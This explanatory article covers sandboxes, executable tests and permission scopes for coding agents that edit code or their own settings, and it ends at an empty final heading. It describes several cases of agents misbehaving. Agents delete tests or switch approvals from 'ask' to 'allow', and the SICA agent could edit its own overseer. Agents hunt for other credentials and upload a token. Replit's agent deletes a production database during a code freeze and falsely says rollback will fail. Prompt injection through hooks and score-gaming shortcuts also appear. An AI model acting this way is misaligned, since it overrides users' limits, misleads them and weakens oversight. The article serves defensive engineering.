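# Sandboxes, executable tests and permission scopes for AI agents that modify code or runtime configuration

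## What changes when an AI agent edits code or its own settings

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a file editor or an API, over several steps. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns that text into commands and returns the results to the model. The harness also holds the prompts, tools, control flow, memory and limits. Coding agents began by writing and repairing other people's software. Many can now also edit the settings under which software runs, and some rewrite their own harness. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 108 methods by which a coding agent updates itself from experience, 75 of them from 2026. They chose the methods by hand, so the count shows where researchers focused, not how well the methods work.

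Engineers use sandboxes, executable tests and permission scopes to contain and check an AI agent's edits to code or its own settings. How important these controls are depends on what the agent is editing.

### The user's program, the settings and the agent itself

An agent that maintains a company's billing program might rewrite one function to fix a failure on invoices dated 29 February. A mistake in that function can do real damage wherever the program runs, but the edit does not change the agent that handles the next ticket.

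Suppose a person has to approve each of the agent's shell commands, and the agent changes one word in a settings file from "ask" to "allow". That file is part of the runtime configuration, which is the group of settings a system reads while it runs, such as tool lists, permissions, model choice, timeouts and spending limits. The billing program's code hasn't changed, but from then on every shell command, on every ticket, runs without anyone seeing it first.

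The agent might also edit its harness or its execution graph, which defines the steps of an agent system, their order and the data passed between them. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) describes each node in such a graph as a single action (a model call, a tool call or a validation step) with its own prompt, tool descriptions and choice of model. If the agent deletes the node that runs the test suite before a ticket closes, all later tickets will close untested. They will probably also close faster, which makes the edit look like an improvement.

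Zhou and colleagues formalise the distinction by writing the agent at round *t* as Aₜ = (Sₜ, Hₜ, θₜ), where S stands for its memory, skills, tools and context, H for its harness, workflow and team structure, and θ for the model's weights. Running Aₜ on a task produces a software artefact zₜ, a record τₜ of what the agent did, and feedback fₜ such as test results. The invoice fix changes z, while the other two edits change A, which is used in every later run. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the scope of an edit as more informative than its size in lines of code.

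Changing only the harness can change an agent's results substantially. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a benchmark of 50 mobile-app tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one coding harness and 12% in another. The difference is between one task and six, so the sixfold ratio is weak evidence by itself. In an older comparison on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks with a task-specific harness and 6.7% with a general-purpose one. An agent that can edit its harness controls something that affects its results about as much as the choice of model.

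### What each control settles

A sandbox is an environment that enforces limits on which files, network addresses and processes a program can reach, which restricts what a change can affect while it runs. An executable test runs the changed system and returns pass or fail without relying on anyone's opinion, showing whether the system behaves as specified in the cases the test covers. A permission scope is the set of actions, files, credentials and settings that an agent may use or change, and it determines whether the agent was allowed to make the change at all.

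Gertler and colleagues argue that a strong sandbox does not make up for loose permissions, because the two fail independently. A correctly isolated process can still carry out an unauthorised and destructive operation inside its own workspace. In the billing example, the agent could delete the only copy of last year's invoices from a folder inside an intact sandbox. A cautious approval policy also cannot contain a process that has already escaped its isolation.

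Tests leave a different gap because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, they check only selected behaviour. Working code may still be insecure or badly made. The edit from "ask" to "allow" would pass every billing test because it touches no billing code. An agent that has full authority to fix the invoice function and works in a flawless sandbox can still calculate the tax incorrectly.

A written instruction does none of these jobs. Gertler and colleagues class standing instructions to an agent as context given to the model, not as enforced rules. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) likewise argue in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* that plain-text safety rules need code that blocks disallowed tool calls at run time.

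When agents build their own tools, it is easy to confuse writing a tool with having permission to use it. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends keeping the two separate, so that creating a tool never gives the agent permission to use it. Our billing agent may write a script that issues refunds, but running that script against the live payment system should require a separate decision.

### Proposed and adopted configurations

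Changes to a company's software usually pass through review before release. With an agent's own settings that step is easy to lose, because saving the file may be enough to put the change into force. Zhou and colleagues keep the two moments apart. An update mechanism U takes the current agent, the record of its run and the feedback, and produces a candidate, which the tilde marks as a proposal:

Ãₜ₊₁ = U(Aₜ, τₜ, fₜ)

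The candidate replaces the current agent only if it is accepted:

Aₜ₊₁ = Ãₜ₊₁ on acceptance, and otherwise Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ

The two equations are almost trivial mathematically and don't specify who accepts a candidate or on what evidence, but they have practical consequences. The old configuration has to stay in force until the decision, so the candidate must be kept in a separate branch or copy. If the agent that wrote the candidate can also accept it, the two equations reduce to one.

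Engineers use the term "gate" for the point where a person or program accepts or refuses a change based on stated evidence. In Shah and Kathrotia's version, a change passes the gate only if the modified code has actually run and the new harness does at least as well as the starting one on validation tasks kept out of the search. The code must have run because a patch that never executes can pass any test by chance. Zhou and colleagues warn that when a repaired program passes its tests, the result supports the repair but doesn't show that the general lesson the agent drew from it and stored for later is sound. Testing the lesson requires running the updated agent and the old one on the same kind of tasks with the same budget and comparing the results.

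A gate that reviews one change at a time can also miss the combined effect of several changes. Gertler and colleagues call this progressive envelope degradation. They imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, later gives a new tool write access, and finally switches off the approval requirement for that tool. Each step might look tolerable on its own, but together they weaken the checking and widen the agent's authority. Catching this requires comparing the current configuration with an earlier one, as well as inspecting the latest edit.

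### One self-editing loop, step by step

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) built and released the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). It is a good system to study because its loop is short and they published results for every version. Unlike earlier work, in which one agent improved another, SICA uses a single agent that both solves the benchmark tasks and edits the Python code it consists of. Its weights never change.

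The starting version could open, close and overwrite files, run shell commands, do simple arithmetic and hand subtasks to sub-agents.

1. A runner program puts the current version through a set of benchmarks and stores the results in an archive with those of all earlier versions.
2. The runner picks the best version so far by a utility score.
3. That version reads the archive, chooses an improvement and writes it into the code, which becomes the next version.

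For each problem the utility is

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

and a run that hits the 300-second limit loses half of its utility. In a typical editing round one sub-agent studied the archive and recommended a feature. A second wrote the feature along with tests for it, debugged until those tests passed, and handed over to a third, which checked the result again.

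Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000 in model calls, SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on 50 fixed questions from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects with tests that a repair must pass. The score fluctuated between versions, from 44% at version 12 to 27% at version 13, 53% at version 14 and 51% at version 15. With 50 questions, chance can shift a score near the middle of the range by about 7 percentage points (one standard error). Much of the variation between neighbouring versions therefore means little, but the rise from 17% to around 50% is too large to dismiss as chance.

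It is less clear what the rise measures, because the questions that helped to choose each parent version also supplied the reported result. None of them served as a held-out test, meaning one that the agent making the change can neither read nor run at will. Robeyns and colleagues also say that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper file editing, which made a large difference to scores under the five-minute limit. The loop produced little improvement on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, where the underlying model was already strong. The models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, are now several generations old, so the percentages are only of historical interest.

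SICA has selection but no real gate. Every version enters the archive, good or bad, and the utility score only determines which one to build on. This was enough to deal with version 13, which was slower and dearer than version 12 and did worse on three of the four benchmarks, so that the runner had no reason to build on it. But the algorithm as printed returns the newest version, which at that point no benchmark has scored. Anyone who deployed that output would be adopting a proposal. (In the reported run all the versions, 0 to 15, did get scores.)

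The agent's containment was modest. In the project's README, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, the developers tell users always to run the agent in the Docker container provided, a packaged environment with its own file system, because this gives "some isolation" from the host machine. The container protected the user's files from accidents, but the agent still had internet access and could reach the user's keys for the model providers, which were available inside the container. An optional token also allowed it to visit web pages. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports a stricter setup, in which self-modification and evaluation ran in containers without network access and with the host's files mounted read-only. It credits this protocol to earlier systems of its type, a family that includes the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, another agent that rewrites its own code and tests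 each change on coding benchmarks.

A second language model, the overseer, looked at a summary of the run every 30 seconds by default. It could send the working agent a message or, after at least one warning, cancel it. People could follow events on a web page. The overseer was mostly meant to catch loops, wasted effort and drift from the task, rather than to judge whether an edit was safe to keep. Robeyns and colleagues state that the agent could edit the oversight mechanisms like everything else. Two of the four benchmarks in the main run were also in the agent's own codebase. The agent seems to have left both the overseer and the benchmarks alone, since the list of 14 updates consists almost wholly of tools for editing and searching code and no entry touches either one. But this was a single run with 2024-era models, and nothing in the design prevented such edits.

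Review of self-edits has since become more formal. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a system in which reviewers check an agent's changes to its own harness before they take effect. The paper acknowledges that language-model reviewers can share the agent's blind spots.

### Where bad changes come from

The most obvious problems are accidental. Shah and Kathrotia give the example of a new output filter that removes the error trace a new verification step needs to read. Both edits are reasonable and would pass review separately. They also cite an experiment in which an optimiser (a program or agent that repeatedly changes another agent, or itself, to raise a measured score) edited all the modules of a harness at once. The edited harness did worse than the unedited one on held-out terminal tasks.

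In prompt injection, an outsider manipulates an agent by planting text that the model treats as a command. This is possible because the model receives the web pages, bug reports and database entries it reads in the same stream of text as its instructions. Gertler and colleagues describe a reported vulnerability in which text from ordinary users reached a coding agent connected to a database and could trigger actions under the agent's authority. Prompt injection can do more harm when an agent edits itself, because a planted instruction that gets into the harness remains after the task ends. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) includes SICA among its case studies of how poisoned benchmarks can contaminate self-modifying agents.

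Score-seeking can occur without a mistake or an attacker, because an optimiser keeps whatever scores best, even if it is a shortcut. Shah and Kathrotia report coding agents that recovered the human-written fix from material left in the test environment, and evolutionary searches that produced programs which passed every visible check but failed completely on held-out inputs. SICA's utility function leaves room for such shortcuts. It would give 0.5 (0 + 0.25 + 0.25) to an agent that gave up at once on every problem at no cost, the same as to one that solved every problem but used the full $10 and nearly all of the 300 seconds. SICA did not drift towards giving up, but it did fit itself to its tests in a milder way. In round 9 it built a symbol finder based on parsing code, which Robeyns and colleagues suspect exploited the benchmarks' heavy use of Python.

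A loosened test assertion looks the same whether it was a slip, the result of a planted instruction, or the easiest way to get a higher score. But the cause affects which checks are useful. Rerunning the existing tests will catch many accidents. It will not catch an edit that the optimiser selected because it passes those tests, or a planted instruction that sends a credential elsewhere without changing the tested behaviour.

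## Deciding what the agent may change and which actions need approval

Tests can't catch every harmful edit, so engineers have to decide beforehand what the agent may change. They record that decision in a permission scope, which sorts each file, command, credential and setting into one of three classes: free to change, changeable after approval, or fixed. The agent can't change anything fixed, even if the user would approve the change during a task. A person has to edit the file by hand.

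### Sorting one repository

An edit can be free if it is easy to undo and has no effect until a person or a test has checked it. Anything that alters the controls themselves should be fixed, and so should anything that nobody could restore. Most of what remains needs approval. For the billing agent's repository, the result might look like this:

| Part of the repository | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
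| Source files, such as the invoice function | Free, on a separate branch | Version control keeps the old text, and customers see nothing until someone merges the branch |
| New tests | Free | A new test adds a check without removing one |
| Existing tests | Approval | Loosening an assertion lets wrong code pass |
| Build scripts and the list of outside packages | Approval | They run on the build server, often with more authority than the agent has |
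| Deployment settings | Approval by a second person | A mistake reaches customers directly |
| Agent settings: permission rules, hooks, skills, tool servers, standing instructions | Fixed | They determine what the agent can do next time, and some of them run as code |
| Production database | Fixed; the agent works on a copy with invented records | A deleted invoice may be gone for good |
| Passwords and access keys | Fixed | Whoever reads a key can use it elsewhere |

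Some of these placements are judgement calls. A one-person company, for example, has no second person to ask for approval, so it might do better to make its deployment settings fixed.

Commands also need to be sorted into those the agent can run without approval, such as the billing tests, and those that need it. For the remaining commands, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* offers a starting list from Anthropic's coding agent. Its default rules for automatic approval let the agent install packages that the repository already declares and push work to its own branch. They block production deployments, pushes straight to the main branch, and changes to the agent's own permission settings.

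File rules and command rules can also undo each other. If the agent may edit any Python file and run Python without asking, it can do whatever Python can do on that machine, and the finer rules about commands hardly matter. This is a common mistake. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands, and many of those rules covered a whole interpreter such as Python.

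No list will be complete, so the scope also needs a rule for anything it leaves out. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI Red Team (security staff who attack AI systems to find weak points), recommends refusing everything unlisted by default and letting the user approve exceptions case by case. It also recommends an organisation-wide list of refusals that no user can override. Under this guidance, the agent can read and write freely inside the project folder, except for configuration files.

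Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether a language model could sort tools by type of action from their names and descriptions, using 120 tools that three people had already labelled. None of the descriptions was written to mislead, but under a simulated "never" rule for each type of action, the model still let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked. Yan concludes that this method isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

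### Settings files that run as code

Agent settings can include programs as well as preferences. A hook is a shell command that the harness runs when a certain event occurs, such as the user submitting a prompt. A skill packages instructions for a type of task and can include scripts. A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to the agent, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and its entry in the settings may contain the command that starts it.

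The danger comes from the delay between writing a file and running it. Suppose a planted instruction in a bug report leads the billing agent to alter a hook. The edit has no immediate effect, and most sandboxes permit it because the file is inside the agent's own project folder. Later the harness runs the hook, often outside the sandbox and with the developer's authority. NVIDIA warns that if the altered file is in the shared repository by then, it can affect everyone who clones the repository. Files of standing instructions pose a less direct risk because the model only reads them, but altering them gives an outsider lasting influence over the agent.

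NVIDIA therefore lists blocking these writes as one of three mandatory controls, along with limits on network access and on writing outside the project folder. Under its guidance, approval can't override the block, so a person must edit the file directly to change it.

Claude Code is less strict by default. Anthropic's documentation describes protected paths, including the agent's own settings folder, where no write goes through automatically unless the user has turned off all permission checks. The user can still approve such a write when asked, which puts these files in the approval class. A team that prefers NVIDIA's position can add a deny rule, which applies in every mode. Claude Code also prevents a downloaded repository from setting its own level of supervision. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that a project's settings file cannot turn on automatic approval,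 and that if the file is set to skip permission checks, the session starts in manual mode instead.

NVIDIA's rule is the better default, mainly because people are bad at noticing the one dangerous prompt among many (figures below). An agent whose job is to improve its own settings can still work under this rule. It can write its proposal to an ordinary file that no program loads, and a person or a gate can check the proposal and then copy it into place, as in the two-step update of Zhou and colleagues. An optimiser that produces hundreds of such proposals needs further limits on what it may propose.

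### Credentials, and approvals that expire

A coding agent usually runs under the account of the developer who started it, so by default it can use every password and key that the developer can. Least privilege means giving the agent only the access it needs for the current task. For the invoice fix, that is permission to read one repository and write to one branch.

Credentials come up repeatedly in Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent hit a login error and searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes such cases to overeagerness, in which the model takes more initiative than the user intended in order to finish the job. Agents can also give others too much access. In a later case from Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only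 access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Automatic review caught the mismatch.

Short-lived tokens limit the damage from a leak. If the billing agent's token expires after an hour, a copy that turns up in a log the next day is useless. But expiry does little to prevent misuse within the hour, and almost nothing if the agent can renew the token itself. It is safer if the agent never holds the secret. NVIDIA recommends secret injection. For example, a program outside the sandbox can add the key to each permitted request. The agent then can't copy the key, though it can still misuse the service.

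*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a task needs a permission by taking it away. The framework translates a repository's instruction files for agents into a formal list of permissions, removes one, and runs the task with and without it in suitably restricted sandboxes. If both results pass the functional tests, the permission was unnecessary for that task, and the file that included it looks suspicious. In the evaluation, the method caught all 314 attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless rule files. Shi and colleagues built it to detect malicious instructions, but a team could also use it to remove unnecessary permissions from a legitimate scope. The results depend on what the tests cover. If no test includes an invoice in a foreign currency, for example, access to the exchange-rate service will look unnecessary.

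Approvals also need to expire, and a change in what was approved matters more than how much time has passed. Say a developer approves a tool server that looks up exchange rates. A month later, someone edits the server's settings so that the same name starts a program that can also upload files. If the harness stored the approval under the server's name, it treats the new program as already approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points to research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved.

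An approval should apply only to what the person saw. The harness can store the approval with a hash, a short code computed from the approved content that changes whenever the content does. For the exchange-rate server, the hash should cover the start command, its arguments, the program version and the list of permissions, plus the script if the command starts one. The harness computes the hash again before each start, and the approval lapses if the two codes differ. NVIDIA goes further for actions that break the sandbox's isolation, such as a new network connection, and calls for approval every time. Both rules increase the number of approval prompts.

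### The Replit and Kiro incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent from Replit, an online development platform. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze. The Japanese trade outlet @IT reported that more than 1,200 records were lost and that Lemkin had told the agent eleven times in plain language not to make changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told him a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data by hand.

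The agent's database permission was too wide. At the time, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, so nobody could let the agent alter test data without also letting it delete live data. The code freeze existed only as text in a conversation, so no program enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company began separating development and production databases automatically, which addresses the cause. It also announced a planning-only mode. NDTV reports that Masad pointed out the existing one-click restore from backup, but this was of limited use to the customer because the agent had told him it wouldn't work.

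The second case is in dispute. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* summarises reports that AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, was down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China in mid-December 2025. Engineers had allegedly let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the environment. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cited employees who said that AI tools received the same permissions as their operators. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which would normally have been required. The Decoder quotes a senior employee from the same article, who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

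In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. It said the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries, and called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". After the interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access.

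Amazon and the Financial Times disagree much more about blame than about permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", so by its own account the role was too broad, and the new peer-review rule adds the missing approval. Amazon does not say in its statement whether Kiro carried out the deletion. A person with that role could have done the same damage, as Amazon argues, but an engineer fixing a minor bug would rarely start by deleting the environment, so a role that causes no trouble when people use it may still be too broad for an agent.

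Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. How much that helps depends on what people do when it asks.

### How well people review approval prompts

Users approve most of the actions that coding agents ask permission to take. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August its figure was 97%. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a rate of 97.1% over one week of command-line sessions, 13.4% of which began with approvals switched off. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless. Testing whether users would notice a harmful request requires planting one.

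Anthropic measured how often people stop dangerous commands at permission prompts and published the result in August 2026, when it made automatic approval the default for most of its plans. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier, tested on the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

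People stopped only six commands that the classifier missed. Adding human review to the classifier would therefore have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, leaving 110 uncaught.

The 13.6% rate may not apply to working developers. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Each saw a single planted command, and Anthropic chose which commands counted as dangerous. The comparison also omits how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome, since it sells the agent, was announcing this feature, and advertises that business users who adopt it ship about 25% more code changes. It might well have given a less favorable result less publicity. Still, the gap is so large that these problems would have to account for most of it before careful manual approval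 looked like the stronger control.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at production level that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and people who approve by hand may be working on different kinds of tasks.

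Some independent evidence supports this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among developers who knew of a security incident, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. These are self-reports from volunteers, and the survey can't establish causation.

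In Yan's experiment, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Those who had to approve each action individually blocked about 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. But their prompts were few and in plain language, and more than a third were bad. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command in a long run of good ones, which is closer to what a developer faces.

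A second group in Yan's study wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the overreach came up, they approved two thirds of it, and they blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group that decided everything case by case. Yan recruited extra people for this group after the initial random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the 16 "never" rules blocked 31 actions without anyone having to notice them. People who sort a repository into these categories will also be tempted to choose "ask", because it postpones the decision, but they will then have to decide when they are busy and have already answered dozens of prompts.

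Few actions should require approval, and the requests people see should be worth reading. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the difference must reflect taste, since a plan gives people more to disagree with, but it suggests that they read plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes major platforms moving in this direction. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk operations. The document also cites a Google DeepMind warning about attacks that deliberately wear reviewers out.

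### Classifiers that approve on the user's behalf

If people approve nearly everything, a program can take over the routine approvals. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading and searching need no approval, and neither do ordinary edits inside the project folder, because version control can undo them. Shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, then a second stage reasons through the blocked actions and allows most of them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. It doesn't receive tool output either, because that may contain planted instructions. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

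How well this works depends heavily on how obvious the danger is. The classifier missed 11% of the clearly dangerous commands in the August experiment. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, Anthropic found that it missed about nine, or 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

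*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted extent of the action was not. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that the test found a miss rate of up to 81% and that 36.8% of actions never reached the classifier. File edits inside the project can bypass it, which is another reason not to let the agent change settings files without approval. Those figures date from April 2026, and Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since. In a pilot with the safety company Apollo Research, its miss rate on synthetic attacks, including some Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12% to 7%.

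Anthropic reports that in tests by a contractor, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with no permission checks, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Because the models resisted nearly every attack on their own, auto mode had almost nothing left to catch, and the result is limited evidence of how well its classifier works.

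Automatic approval has nevertheless become normal. Claude Code sessions in the terminal now start in this mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Amazon added an optional version to Kiro in November 2026. Kiro applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules first and sends only the actions they don't cover to a language model. In a week of internal use, the rules settled about 70% of actions. Of the rest, the model handled roughly 97% without asking anyone, referred about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. These figures don't measure how often the model's decisions were wrong.

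It makes sense to apply fixed rules first to block what must never happen, then use a classifier for routine actions and have a person review the few that deserve attention. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. As Giri and Raina acknowledge, approval doesn't limit what a shell command can reach once it is running.

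## Building the sandbox

A reviewer or classifier approves the text of a command before it runs. The running command has the developer's permissions and can start other programs that nobody reviewed. For example, the billing agent's test suite might load dozens of outside packages, any of which could open files or contact a server. A sandbox limits what the command and any programs it starts can do.

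### From the agent's request to the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the disk, the memory and the network connection. Other programs can't use these directly, so they send the kernel a request, known as a system call, and the kernel either carries it out or returns an error. Most sandboxes for coding agents give the kernel extra rules for one program and its descendants.

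Suppose the billing agent runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a developer's Mac, and it wants to run the invoice tests.

1. The model produces text that names the shell tool and the command.
2. Codex compares the request with its approval policy. Routine commands inside the project folder need no approval.
3. Codex writes a policy for this command. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, gives a simplified version. It refuses everything by default, then allows the command to read any file and to write inside the project folder, except in two subfolders that hold Git's records and Codex's settings. It refuses all network connections.
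4. Codex starts the command through a macOS program that applies the policy. Apple's name for this mechanism is Seatbelt.
5. One test saves a sample invoice in the project folder, and the kernel allows it. Another tries to fetch today's exchange rate. The kernel refuses the connection, so the test fails with an error.
6. Codex passes the error to the model. The agent can rewrite the test to use a stored exchange rate, or it can ask the user for network access.

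The kernel checks what a program tries to do, regardless of how the command in step 5 is worded. NVIDIA gives this as the reason for enforcing limits in the operating system. A harness can inspect a command before it starts but cannot inspect the programs that the command then launches, and attackers often use a permitted tool to call a forbidden one.

At step 6, Claude Code adds a way to run commands outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, when the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission process. This is convenient for a developer at the keyboard, but for unattended work an administrator should turn it off with a single setting.

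### Why file and network isolation need each other

File isolation limits which files a program can read and which it can change. Network isolation limits which addresses it can contact. Claude Code enforces network isolation with a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. All traffic from the sandboxed command must pass through the proxy, which checks the requested domain against an allowlist.

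Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that filesystem isolation and network isolation are each weak alone. Suppose the billing agent follows an instruction planted in a bug report. If it can't change files outside the project but the network is open, it can still read the developer's login keys and send them to a stranger. If the network is closed but the agent can write anywhere, it can alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox, where the network is open.

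Teams therefore have to consider both file and network restrictions whenever they loosen either. A developer may give the agent write access to a shared tools folder because a build failed without it, without considering network access. But if other programs on the machine run files from that folder, they will run the agent's changes with their own network access.

### Processes, memory and time

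A program can stay within its file and network permissions and still use up all the memory, start thousands of copies of itself, or run forever, usually by accident. This matters most when an optimiser scores hundreds of candidates, because one endless loop can hold up the whole search. Linux control groups (cgroups) can cap the memory, processor time and number of processes for a group of programs. A timer outside the sandbox can limit how long the group runs. When time runs out, it should stop the whole group, because stopping only the first program can leave the processes it started running.

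The sandbox also has to separate the command from other programs on the same machine. Some of those programs accept requests over local connections, and a sandboxed command could use them to do things the sandbox prevents it from doing directly. *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes how the editor blocks these connections. On a Mac, it allows access only to a list of system services that developer tools need, and the list leaves out services that could launch programs outside the sandbox.

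### Restrictions inside the programming language

The simplest design removes dangerous functions from the programming language without changing the operating system. *ExecuGraph* (Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a system of six agents that writes short Python functions and accepts them only if they pass tests. Each candidate function runs in a new Python process with a 5-second limit. The process has a reduced set of built-in functions, so the code can't open a file for writing or load the standard modules for network connections, operating-system access or starting other programs. The process also doesn't inherit its parent's environment variables, which may contain access tokens.

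All of this takes little code and no special software, and Deekshith and colleagues ran their experiments on an ordinary Windows laptop. But the candidate runs under the same user account and kernel as everything else on the laptop. The restrictions sit inside the Python interpreter that runs the untrusted code, and Python's designers never meant it to contain hostile code. If a candidate gets around the restrictions, there is no second barrier. Deekshith and colleagues acknowledge that they have no kernel-level isolation and that anyone facing adversaries would need something stronger. The method also covers only Python, so a second language would need its own sandbox. The researchers chose problems with inputs of at most 1 MB so that memory pressure would not confuse their analysis of failures.

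Their results give some idea of how often such a sandbox causes failures. On 30 textbook problems, sandbox violations made up 13% of failed attempts when a single agent had one try, 40% when it could retry, and 41% with the full team of agents. No failure came from the 5-second limit. The published pass rates and error counts imply that, in the condition with retries, the sandbox stopped every attempt at one exercise, building a priority queue. A priority queue is a list that returns its smallest item first. It doesn't need the network or the disk, so the code most likely used a harmless feature that the restrictions had removed. A team that adopts this design will probably need to adjust the list of forbidden functions, and each function it allows again makes the sandbox a little weaker.

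Language-level restrictions are a reasonable choice for short functions from a cooperative model. But a coding agent needs a shell, and these restrictions are useless once the agent can start a program written in another language.

### Operating-system rules on the user's machine

Claude Code, Codex and Zed all rely on the operating system instead. On a Mac they use Seatbelt, as in the example above, and on Linux they use bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own view of the disk. Codex starts bubblewrap with the whole disk mounted read-only and the project folder mounted on top as writable. Claude Code also uses seccomp, a Linux feature that filters system calls by type, to block local connections between programs. Landlock, another Linux feature, lets a program give up its own access to files before it runs anything risky. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists Landlock as a fallback for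 Linux machines where bubblewrap can't work normally.

These rules have almost no effect on speed, but they stop some tools from working. Docker, the most widely used container software, doesn't run inside Claude Code's sandbox, and on a Mac some common command-line tools for cloud services can't verify secure connections there. Anthropic suggests adding such tools to a list of exceptions that run outside the sandbox. An organisation can require all its developers to use the sandbox, but it can't lock this list, so any developer can add to it.

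Seatbelt is also hard for outsiders to check. The program that applies its policies comes with every Mac, but Willison (2025) found that it was little known and "grossly under-documented".

A sandboxed command shares the kernel, the user account and, by default, nearly every readable file with the rest of the machine. Parts of the agent may also run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, while the file-editing tools, tool servers and hooks run directly on the machine. Permission rules still apply to the file tools, but hooks and tool servers are separate programs with no such limits, which is another reason to keep the agent from editing their settings. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package still in research preview, applies the same operating-system rules to all of Claude Code.

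### The defaults in Claude Code and Codex

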